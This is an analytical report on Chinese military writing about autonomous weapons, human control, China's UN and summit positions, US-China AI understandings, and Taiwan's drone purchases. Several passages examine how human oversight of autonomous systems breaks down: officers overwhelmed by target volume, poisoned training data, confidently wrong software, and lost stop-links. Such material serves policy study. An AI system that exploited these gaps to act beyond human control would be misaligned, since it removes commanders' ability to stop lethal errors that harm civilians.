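- **On the loop:** the machine acts unless a person stops it. A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can switch it off.
- **Out of the loop:** nobody takes part once the system is running. A submarine drone with no radio link waits in a strait for one class of warship and attacks when it hears one.

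These positions, like levels of autonomy, can differ from task to task. Supervision gives a person little control if the machine acts faster than the person can follow. If the ship's gun fires two seconds after detecting a missile, the sailor can stop the second burst but probably not the first.

### Where PLA writers would keep people

In their August 2026 article on military agents, Kong and colleagues called for a structure with the "human in the loop, supported by intelligence" (人在回路、智能支撑). Their proposal was less strict than that phrase suggests, because they also wanted planners to decide which steps an agent completes by itself. They asked who would be responsible when an agent decided on its own to kill. They treated that as a question the PLA must answer to win future wars, and did not propose forbidding such decisions.

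Sheng and colleagues expect people to move toward supervision and perhaps out of the loop, but they also insist in their November article that humans keep "final control" (最终控制权). The two ideas are compatible only if final control doesn't require a human to approve each attack. It might mean writing the rules beforehand and being able to halt the operation, which a commander could do for a thousand strikes without seeing any of the targets.

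The articles appeared twelve weeks apart and have different authors, so they are poor evidence that policy changed in between. PLA writers have disagreed about this for years. The most detailed proposal that Iida found came in 2019 from Yuan Yun and two co-authors, who divided decisions by level:

| Level | Decisions | Who should make them |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets and permitting attacks, above all in air, missile and network defense | AI, except in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives or in complex surroundings |
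| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, allocating resources | People, who could transfer part of this authority to AI |
| Strategic | When to start and stop fighting, and the control of weapons that cause mass casualties | People, with AI only assisting |

Under this scheme, people would decide whether to go to war, but machines would often decide whom to shoot. Its weakness is that a machine's tactical decision could start a war, for example if an automated air defense battery shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft near Taiwan. The exception for politically sensitive cases would help only if someone recognized the danger in advance and put an officer back in charge of the battery.

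Others took stronger positions on both sides. Li Minghai thought advances in neural networks might eventually let AI make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Wang Ronghui of the army's armored forces academy expected people to remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders" of war. Iida concluded that most writers wanted people to have the final say at high levels, but he found no consensus and no settled term for joint decisions by people and machines.

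### The dangers they name

PLA writers do discuss what could go wrong. Kong and colleagues focus on responsibility and loss of control, and Sheng and colleagues cover most of the other dangers in this table.

| Danger | What the writers fear | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A more autonomous agent is less predictable, and one error could set off a disastrous chain | Several "safety valves" and emergency procedures, built in from the design stage |
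| Opaque reasoning | Nobody notices a misjudgment in time or can find its cause | Traceable software, human checks at set points, and a handover to people when the system is unsure |
| Poisoned data | An enemy corrupts the data a model learns from, or tricks its sensors | Software that watches for trouble and isolates it |
| Failures that spread | One faulty part misleads others that act on its output automatically | Scattered hardware, mesh networks and functions that can run separately |
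| Blurred responsibility | Nobody clearly answers for a killing | Ethical red lines and rules that divide responsibility |
| A lower threshold for war | Autonomous attack weapons make fighting easier to start and misjudgment likelier | Final human control and international limits |

Kong and colleagues' proposal on responsibility is their least developed. They want clear boundaries between the responsibilities of the people involved but do not say where to draw them. If a swarm sank a fishing boat, investigators could blame the commander who chose the area, the officers who wrote the rules, the engineers who last updated the software or the unit that supplied its training images.

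They also warn that soldiers who rely on military agents will lose their own skills, so a unit's fighting ability could drop sharply when the system fails. This would undermine several of the other safeguards, because the people meant to take over in an emergency would be out of practice. They recommend continuing to train people in combat and command.

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020), in *管控好智能化风险*, a *PLA Daily* commentary, explained how AI could make war more likely. They imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI quickly picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers. The faster one side can decide and strike, the less time its opponent has to respond, so each side has more reason to attack first because it might lose the chance by waiting. Xu and Yang also feared that an opponent would mistake a scouting drone for an attack, and that cheap swarms and low casualties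 would make war seem more acceptable.

The writers Takagi surveyed in *Joint Force Quarterly* also warned of an unintended first strike, in which a machine would open fire when no leader had chosen war, unlike the deliberate first strike out of fear that Xu and Yang described. Some worried that operations would move faster than political leaders could, and that a crisis would escalate before those leaders understood it. Others thought AI might kill civilians indiscriminately because it does not understand the laws of war. They also pointed out that military data mixes true reports with the enemy's deceptions, and that an army can seldom check which are true.

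Takagi found these warnings similar to American ones. This suggests that if the PLA is rushing into autonomy, it is not because its thinkers have failed to consider the risks. But Xu and Yang explained that awareness may not be enough, because no great power dares to fall behind, so each has a reason to use systems it does not fully trust.

### Can the safeguards keep up?

Some safeguards take little time in combat because engineers can put them in place before a war. They can test software, separate its functions and program strict limits into it, although software that keeps changing during a campaign would need new tests. Human checks are harder to combine with speed.

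Imagine that a swarm reports ten possible targets a minute. An officer needs 30 seconds to check one, so each officer can check two a minute. The number of officers depends on how many targets the software passes on:

- All of them: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 officers
- Only the 10 percent it is unsure about: 1 ÷ 2 = half of one officer's time
- 60 percent, because the enemy is jamming sensors and using decoys: 6 ÷ 2 = 3 officers

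Sheng and colleagues' idea of handing decisions to a person when the system is unsure is therefore a good compromise in calm conditions. In the third case, however, a single officer would fall behind by four targets a minute. After ten minutes, 40 targets would be waiting, and the officer would need 20 minutes to work through them. The commander could accept the delay or let the software act on weaker evidence, and the pressure to let it act would be greatest when it was least reliable.

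The handover also fails when the software is confidently wrong. Poisoned training images might cause it to identify a hospital ship as a warship without referring the decision to a person. In the second case, nine of the ten targets each minute go unchecked, or 540 an hour. If the software is wrong about 2 percent of those, it makes about 11 errors an hour.

A safety valve has a different weakness, because an order to stop can't reach a drone without a working link. Designers have to choose whether a drone that loses contact keeps attacking. If it stops, the enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, but if it continues, nobody can call it back. The PLA's choice would be better evidence of its policy than any of these articles, but the PLA is unlikely to publish it.

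People can realistically approve every attack when targets are few and slow, such as a headquarters or a large ship, but not in missile defense or a fight between two swarms, where even their supervision may be nominal. PLA writers want speed most in these fast fights and expect machines to do the most in them, so their safeguards would be weakest there.

### Would the party trust a machine?

The party's "absolute leadership" over the army is the PLA's first political principle, and Xi repeated in July that the gun must obey the party. Each larger unit has a party committee that decides important matters collectively and a political commissar who shares authority with the commander. No public PLA document explains how software fits into this arrangement, so any answer is an inference.

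There are good reasons to expect the party to slow autonomy down. A committee cannot meet in the seconds a swarm needs to decide, so it would have to approve rules in advance without being able to predict everything the swarm might do under them. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that China sees AI as a possible danger to the regime and the party as well as to international security. A leader who worries about disloyal officers may also worry about who can reprogram his weapons. The purge also gives officers a reason not to delegate.

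But a leader who distrusts his officers might prefer machines, because officers can take bribes, join factions or refuse an order to fire. Rules written in Beijing and programmed into weapons could also control a distant unit more closely than a telephone call to its commander, who may interpret his orders freely. And some weapons, such as submarine drones, have to act alone because no one can contact them.

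The arguments that party command will not prevent autonomy are stronger for individual shots. Party command requires the army to follow the party's orders, and a weapon could do that by carrying out party-approved rules perfectly, without a person judging each use of force. For decisions with serious political consequences, such as starting a war or attacking an American ship, Xi has strong reasons to keep the choice to himself. The likely result is close to Yuan's scheme, with tight control over major decisions and growing autonomy in individual uses of force.

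The party might then show its caution by limiting who can change the software. If commissars had to approve each new version, they would slow the rapid wartime updates that PLA theorists want, even if they never interfered with a strike.

### China's definition at the United Nations

China has taken part in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since they began. In a 2022 working paper, it divided such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

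1. It is lethal.
2. It works without human control for its whole task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of the conditions, setting or target.
5. It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war.

If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, the definition excludes almost nothing a general would want, since few would order a weapon that they could not stop and that killed at random. Some weapons also fit neither category. The submarine drone waiting for one class of warship isn't unacceptable, because it does not kill regardless of its target, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

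The fifth feature is awkward for the PLA because Kong and colleagues list continued learning as a main characteristic of a military agent, and Sheng and colleagues want the force to evolve during battle. China's diplomats could reply that they object only to learning that exceeds expectations, but Kong and colleagues write that greater autonomy makes an agent less predictable.

The talks have not turned any definition, including China's, into law. In November 2026 governments agreed to hold more talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be binding.

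China's latest white paper on arms control, from November 2025, treats military AI as one of the new fields that need international governance. A white paper states the government's own policy, which the government can change without anyone's consent.

### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first summit's "Call to Action" in 2023 but not the second's "Blueprint for Action" in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, neither China nor the United States endorsed "Pathways to Action", making it the first of the summit documents to lack both countries' endorsement.

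Eighty-five countries attended that summit. Early reports counted 35 supporters, and the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. China was only one reason for the weak result. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign.

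China's delegate, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry, still told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's account of his speech. Li also said that China would advance military intelligentization, avoid an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent. China has no public rule on approving attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of transparency.

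Geopolitechs also summarizes *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang's explanation of China's refusal. Jin wrote that "responsible use" was too vague and that the document could lock in Western technological dominance. He also wrote that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy military AI. The first and last reasons are hard to reconcile, because a vague text that binds nobody would leave China plenty of room. Jin is a journalist, and his reasons may not be the foreign ministry's.

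### The nuclear understanding

China's most specific commitment is about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments had held talks on AI risks that May. According to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), the statement proved that major powers could agree on this subject.

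The understanding covers only the final decision. Software could still interpret radar signals, estimate where missiles will land and recommend a response. If it wrongly reported an attack and gave a leader six minutes to react, the leader would still make the decision, but based on the software's mistake. The understanding also does not cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. AI that helps the PLA find American submarines could make Washington fear for its deterrent without violating the understanding.

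In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, so China did not support it. The vote is another reason for caution because it suggests that China prefers a short bilateral statement to broader rules, although a state can accept human control in principle and still object to a resolution's wording.

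### Talks with the United States in 2026

China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi met President Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm the nuclear understanding and let experts discuss AI in nuclear operations in detail.

Xi and Trump made partial progress in September 2026, when Xi visited the White House. Lonergan compares the two governments' accounts. The US announced a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" and described the dialogue more loosely, as something the countries "can continue". The accounts also used different terms for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports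 that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese readout that Lonergan quotes uses "AI".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in different ways, saying that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

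The first version could cover a drone's choice of a single truck, while the second would allow machines to choose every target in a war as long as a person had started it. "Involved" is also weaker than "approve", because an officer who launches a swarm and then takes no further part in its decisions has been involved. The second version would not rule out the force that Sheng and colleagues describe.

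EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi publicly called at Shenzhen for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation of it. Xi's statement is consistent with Bessent's account but less specific. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

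### What binds China, and what others can check

| Position or commitment | China's part | Legally binding? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN definition of unacceptable weapons (2022) | Its own proposal | No | Hardly, because most of the features depend on software |
| REAIM "Call to Action" (2023) | Endorsed | No | No inspections |
| Nuclear understanding (November 2024) | Agreed with the United States | No | No inspections |
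| Arms control white paper (November 2025) | Its own policy | No | Only by comparing it with later conduct |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action" (February 2026) | Did not endorse | No | Does not apply |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Agreed with the United States | No | Partly, since each side knows whether the other takes part |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | Agreed, according to Bessent | No | No published method |

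The rules that bind China predate military AI. It is a party to the Geneva Conventions and their First Additional Protocol, which require it to distinguish civilians from combatants and to review whether new weapons are lawful. These rules apply to drone swarms as much as to rifles. But they do not require a person to approve each attack, and China does not have to show its weapons reviews to anyone.

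Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it, because an inspector can't tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. The inspector would need to see the code and the unit's orders, which neither military is likely to share, and a software update could change the drone's autonomy after the inspection.

For this reason, Lonergan evaluates the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous without limiting anyone's weapons. By that standard, the incident channel could be useful. If a Chinese drone malfunctioned near an American ship, a quick message might persuade the captain that the incident was not the start of an attack. The channel would work only if someone in Beijing had the authority to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon,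 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

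## How do the United States and Taiwan read it, and is each side reacting to the other?

American officials see China's military AI program as part of preparing the PLA for a possible war over Taiwan, and Taiwan is buying drones to make such a war harder for China to win. In December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that China expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Three months later, US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027. Chinese and American officials each cite the other's forces to argue for more AI and drones, but both countries also have other reasons to buy them.

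Both American assessments predate Xi's July talk, so they cover the program he endorsed, not his instruction. Because they rest largely on secret intelligence, outsiders can read the conclusions but check only part of the evidence.

### The Pentagon on 2027

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), came out on 23 December 2025. It links the centenary goal, the PLA's set of targets for 2027, to three "strategic capabilities":

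| Capability | The Pentagon's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Strategic decisive victory (战略决胜) | Win a conflict at acceptable cost, probably one over Taiwan in which the United States takes part |
| Strategic counterbalance (战略制衡) | Build enough nuclear and other deterrent power to restrain American involvement |
| Strategic deterrence and control (战略慑控) | Keep other countries from joining the war or taking advantage of it |

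The report's summary, which most news stories used, is firmer than its main text. According to the summary, China expects its military to be capable of winning a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In the chapter on strategy, the Pentagon wrote that decisive victory "likely" requires the ability to prevail, that the PLA "probably" has Taiwan in mind, and that China has kept significant requirements of the goal secret.

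The Pentagon also mentioned Chinese media reports that linked the 2027 goals to forcing Taiwan's leaders to negotiate on Beijing's terms. China might achieve that without fighting if its military looked certain to win.

The Pentagon calls multi-domain precision warfare the PLA's core operational concept. Under this concept, the PLA would use a shared network, large amounts of data and AI to find weak points in the way American forces operate, then strike them with whatever weapons were best placed. Xi's July sentence combines networks and AI in a closely similar way. If the Pentagon is right, the PLA is designing its intelligent military system mainly to fight the United States.

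### Why a capability date is not a decision to attack

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published on 18 March 2026, judged that Beijing was not then planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had set no deadline for unification, according to Focus Taiwan. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), the agencies thought Chinese officials believed an amphibious invasion would have a high risk of failure.

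The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) treated this as an apparent retreat from a Pentagon projection that Beijing wanted to take the island by force as early as 2027. But according to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon had described what the PLA should be able to do "if so ordered". ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the March assessment to the Senate and said that China was developing the ability to seize Taiwan by force if necessary, but would probably seek the conditions for peaceful unification.

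The confusion predates both documents. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned of a threat to Taiwan within six years, a period that became known as the "Davidson window", according to Fox News. In 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Many later accounts left out that qualification.

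If the PLA is ready by the end of 2027, Xi will be able to order an attack on Taiwan then or later. According to the assessment quoted in the Taipei Times, his decision would depend on the PLA's condition, Taiwan's politics and whether he expected the United States to intervene. A peaceful 2027 would therefore not prove the Pentagon wrong about the PLA's ability. Missing the target would not guarantee peace either, because Xi might attack with a force he considered unready if he believed that Taiwan was about to declare independence.

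The March judgment has limits too. The agencies said they were looking primarily at the next year, which ends before the PLA's centenary in August 2027. A leader can also change his plans much faster than a shipyard can build landing ships. The Star noted that the assessment came as President Trump was softening his tone toward China, and that the agencies did not explain their reasoning on Taiwan. Politics may have affected the emphasis, but the Pentagon's December report also has a friendly preface that promises to make clear America's "peaceful intentions". Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, found none of the claims about Taiwan particularly surprising, because China has long preferred to take the island without war.

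### What China says the force is for

In July, Xi said better testing and training were to help safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). Defense Minister Dong Jun was more specific the next day. At a reception for the PLA's anniversary, he said the military must "serve as a solid trump card" for reunification and stop separatist plots and foreign military intervention, according to Reuters.

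Dong's 2026 speech confirms that Taiwan is one of the PLA's main purposes, but it is poor evidence of a new plan because he makes similar remarks at this reception every year. Xinhua's *China's defense chief says PLA ready to deter, shatter any separatist activity* (2024) covers his 2024 remarks. In 2025 he promised to foil "any military interference by external forces", according to CGTN (2025), China's international broadcaster. Dong is also not a member of the CMC, so he does not command the forces he was describing. Reuters covered his speech and Xi's in one story, so a reader could easily mistake Dong's words for an explanation of Xi's.

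Chinese officials see no contradiction between these threats and a policy of peace. *PLA celebrates 99th founding anniversary in march toward world-class military* (2026), an article in Botswana's Daily News, calls peace the PLA's "enduring mission". Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would see a war for the island as a defense of China's sovereignty. When the US assessment appeared in March, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that Taiwan was China's "internal affair", according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026). Taiwan has its own elected leaders and armed forces, and its government would regard such a war as an invasion and is preparing for one.

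### Taiwan's drones

Taiwan's legislature passed a six-year drone law on 27 August 2026, four weeks after Xi's talk. It provides NT$240 billion (roughly $7.5 billion) for attack and reconnaissance drones, unmanned boats and a domestic drone industry. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, describes the law in its *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*.

The law was not a response to the talk, since the three main parties' rival plans had already gone forward for legislative review on 16 July, according to ISW's *China & Taiwan Update, July 24, 2026*. The two opposition parties, which together hold a majority, had cut drone money from a special defense budget in May. The government then asked for NT$210 billion to buy 208,200 one-way attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 unmanned boats. The version that passed provides more money but doesn't specify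 quantities, and part of the money is for developing industry.

It also limits spending to NT$40 billion a year unless the legislature approves more. The defense ministry had announced plans to spend NT$42.1 billion on drones in 2027 alone, and Defense Minister Wellington Koo warned that the cap could delay purchases. The money will come from the annual budget, which in 2026 the legislature passed nearly a year late. In September the cabinet proposed a supplementary budget to speed up domestic defense projects (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, September 11, 2026*).

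On the day the law passed, the defense ministry also announced a NT$26.9 billion contract with the American company Anduril for 1,554 Altius-700M attack drones and 478 Altius-600 reconnaissance drones. Dividing each total by the number of machines shows how different the two purchases are:

- The government's original plan: NT$210 billion ÷ 210,966 ≈ NT$1 million each (about $31,000)
- The Anduril contract: NT$26.9 billion ÷ 2,032 ≈ NT$13.2 million each (about $417,000)

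These averages mix several kinds of machine and may include training and spare parts. Still, they show that the drones have different roles. Taiwan would use the cheap drones in large numbers near its beaches, while the Altius-700M can fly up to 160 kilometers and hit ships just off the Chinese coast. Taiwan can also keep making its own drones during a blockade, when American deliveries might not get through.

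Chai and Hsieh, writing for Taiwan's defense institute in 2024, argued that the PLA could threaten Taiwan without matching American forces everywhere. They expected China to remain behind the United States in military AI in the short term, partly because of American technology restrictions. But they thought the PLA could concentrate on particular kinds of operation, or combine existing equipment in new ways.

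### Japan's position

Japan released its annual defense white paper in early August. The Hoover Institution's *Defusing Japan and China's unmanaged security dilemma* lists a 4 August *Japan Times* headline, according to which the challenge from China requires Japan's "overall national strength". The headline does not refer to Xi's instruction.

Missiles are Japan's main military response so far. On 29 July, the day before Xi spoke, the destroyer *Chokai* test-fired a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile with a range of 1,600 kilometers. Japan plans to buy 400 Tomahawks, which could hit targets inside China from a ship near Japan. ISW's *China & Taiwan Update, August 7, 2026* treats Japan's rearmament as a sign that Chinese pressure has failed to keep Japan out of a possible war over Taiwan.

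In a security dilemma, one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The Tomahawks fit this description because Japan can see them as a way to deter an attack, while China sees missiles that could reach its bases.

### The claim about Claude in the Iran war

On the Chinese side, a recent example is the *PLA Daily* article of 12 October, in which Long and colleagues wrote that the United States had used Anthropic's model Claude in the war with Iran. In their account, Claude combined satellite images, drone video and radar signals, automatically generated lists of targets and drew up precise strike plans. They said it played the key role of a "decision-maker" (决策者). They gave no source for this account, which they presented as proof that AI was overturning the traditional way of fighting.

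On 18 March, during the war, Gabbard told the Senate that AI had been used in recent conflicts to "influence targeting and streamline decision-making". She did not name Claude or say which conflicts she meant. Her statement makes it plausible that AI helped choose targets, but it does not support the word "decision-maker". She also said that humans must remain in control of how AI is used.

Whether the software was a "decision-maker" depends on what officers did with the list it produced. If it proposed 100 targets and officers rejected 40 after studying them, the officers would have made the decisions, though the software determined which targets they considered. If they approved all 100 in a few minutes without looking at the evidence, "decision-maker" would be more accurate. Neither Long and colleagues nor Gabbard gave enough information to tell which case is closer to what happened.

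The claim can affect the PLA even if it is exaggerated. An officer who believes American commanders already leave such choices to AI has a reason to hurry, and perhaps to accept less human control in his own unit. Long and colleagues drew the lesson about speed, calling for new kinds of forces to become ready for combat faster.

### Do American officials justify their programs by pointing to China?

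U.S. officials often present their military programs as responses to China, though not all of them. Replicator is the clearest example. When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, she promised thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years and said they would help overcome China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a broader reason in July 2025, when he ordered the armed forces to buy and train with many more small drones. He cited the war in Ukraine and the millions of cheap drones that America's adversaries together produce each year. The US Air Force is also developing wingman drones, and two prototypes first flew in 2025.

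The Pentagon set up Project Maven, its best-known AI program, in 2017. The program's first task was to help analysts search drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. It later grew into a much wider system for handling intelligence and targets. Competition with China may help explain that growth, but not Maven's first use.

By 2026, US intelligence agencies were calling AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" in the field, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Gabbard said China aimed to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030.

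### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces faster than they otherwise would because each is responding to the other. Two countries can buy the same weapons at the same time without racing if both are learning from a third country's war.

Whether a reaction stays limited or becomes an escalating race depends on how much each country spends in response to the other. Suppose one country raises its spending by $10 billion, and each country responds to every extra dollar of the other's with 50 cents of its own. The increases are $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, adding up to $20 billion. If each responded with $1.10 instead, the increases would keep growing until one side ran out of money or changed its policy. Nobody can calculate the real ratio for military AI from public figures, because China does not publish what it spends on it.

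The available evidence is mixed:

| What an arms race should produce | Evidence for one | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Each side names the other as its reason | Hicks on China's mass; Long and colleagues on Claude | Both sides also cite Ukraine |
| One side's move follows the other's | American chip controls, and China's push to use its own chips | The phrase in Xi's instruction came from a five-year plan; Taiwan's drone bills predate his talk |
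| Spending speeds up | China's announced defense budget has nearly doubled under Xi | That is growth of about 6 percent a year, and the 2026 increase was about 7 percent |

The statements are the strongest evidence for a race. According to the Department of Defense, PLA writers call the United States the "strong enemy" and measure their forces against it, and PLA researchers have argued that China's top military strategy should respond to the American defense strategy of 2022. Long and colleagues also argue that the PLA should enlarge its space, cyber, deep-sea and unmanned forces, citing a US Space Force forecast that the service might double in size within ten years.

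However, officials in both countries have an interest in making such arguments, because a rival's program helps them justify requests for money, even for equipment that officers already wanted. PLA theorists also believe that technical progress will bring intelligentized war whatever Washington does. The war in Ukraine gives every military a reason to buy drones. ISW's *China & Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* cites a report in *The Economist*, based on anonymous sources, that PLA soldiers had trained in drone warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd.

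Paul Scharre, an American specialist in military AI, argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race because AI took up too small a share of defense spending. He still thought the competition was dangerous, since a military that believed it was in a race might deploy AI before testing it properly. His point about spending may be out of date, as armies now buy far more AI and drones, but belief in a race can still lead to rushed testing.

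The evidence on spending and timing therefore doesn't support calling this an "arms race", though the term fits much of what officials say. The reaction is easiest to see between China and Taiwan, because Taiwan buys coastal attack drones mainly to stop a Chinese landing.

### Which side is ahead?

No public source counts each side's military AI systems or usable drones, so the best available comparison uses indirect measures:

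| Measure | Who seems to lead | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | United States, by a narrowing margin | Commercial models do not show what a military can do with them |
| Advanced AI chips | United States | Many military uses need few chips |
| Spending on all military equipment in 2024 | China, by about $6 billion | An estimate that covers far more than AI and drones |
| Use of AI in recent wars | United States | Fighting Iran is little guide to fighting China |
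| Making small drones cheaply | China | Civilian factories would have to switch to military models |

The spending estimate comes from the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, which put the PLA's 2024 equipment purchases at $158 billion, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That is about 4 percent more than the Pentagon spent, a small gap for an estimate of a largely secret budget. A dollar may also buy more in a Chinese factory, and the United States already owns equipment from decades of higher spending.

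Distance could matter more than any of these measures in a war over Taiwan. The PLA could launch drones from its own coast, while American forces would have to bring theirs across the Pacific or keep them at bases within range of Chinese missiles. But the PLA would have to land an army and supply it across the strait, and Taiwan would only have to prevent that.

Equipment is also weak evidence of how well people would fight with it. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle, using interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other countries who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. The title is a phrase Chinese military writers use for the complacency of an army that has not fought for decades.
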